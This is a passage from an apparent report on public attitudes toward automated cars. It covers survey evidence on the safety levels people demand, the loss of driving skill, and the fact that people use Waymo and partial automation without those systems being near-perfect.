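None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a different failure rate if using the car made them worse drivers, and no other published survey seems to have asked either. The closest is the AAA Foundation's list of concerns, where 44% of drivers in 2025 were very or extremely concerned about over-reliance on partial automation, but a driver can rely on a system too much without losing any skill.

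The AA Driving School's British survey showed that people have noticed the loss of driving skill. Many also think that driving is getting worse for other reasons. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that 49% of Americans in a 2024 Pew survey said people in their area drove less safely than five years before. The paper found that this concern hardly changes how people rate AI as a driver, because those who worried more were slightly more favourable to AI drivers but also less keen on AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

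The survey questions gave people little reason to think about driving skill. Liu, Yang and Xu told respondents to imagine that self-driving cars would do all their daily travel, and Shariff and colleagues mostly asked about rides in a taxi. Being out of practice doesn't matter for a passenger who never has to take over. The demand for four to five times the safety of human drivers therefore applies to driverless cars, and is weak evidence of what people would demand of a car that may hand control back to its owner. Researchers could test this by repeating the Chinese survey and telling a random half of the respondents that they would have to take over now and then after months of hardly driving.

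### Whether people have waited for near-perfection

People have not required automated cars to be near-perfect before using them. If near-perfect means crashing at one-hundredth of the human rate, Waymo's cars crash about 30 times too often, yet people take half a million rides in them a week. Buyers of partially automated cars have accepted systems that make mistakes often enough to need constant supervision. No company's cars have yet driven far enough to show that they are near-perfect at avoiding deaths.

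So far, though, hardly anyone has had to ride in a driverless car. People who would refuse no matter how safe the car was can still drive themselves or call an ordinary taxi, so their objections have done little to hold the service back. Those objections would matter far more if a city banned manual driving or if human taxi drivers disappeared.
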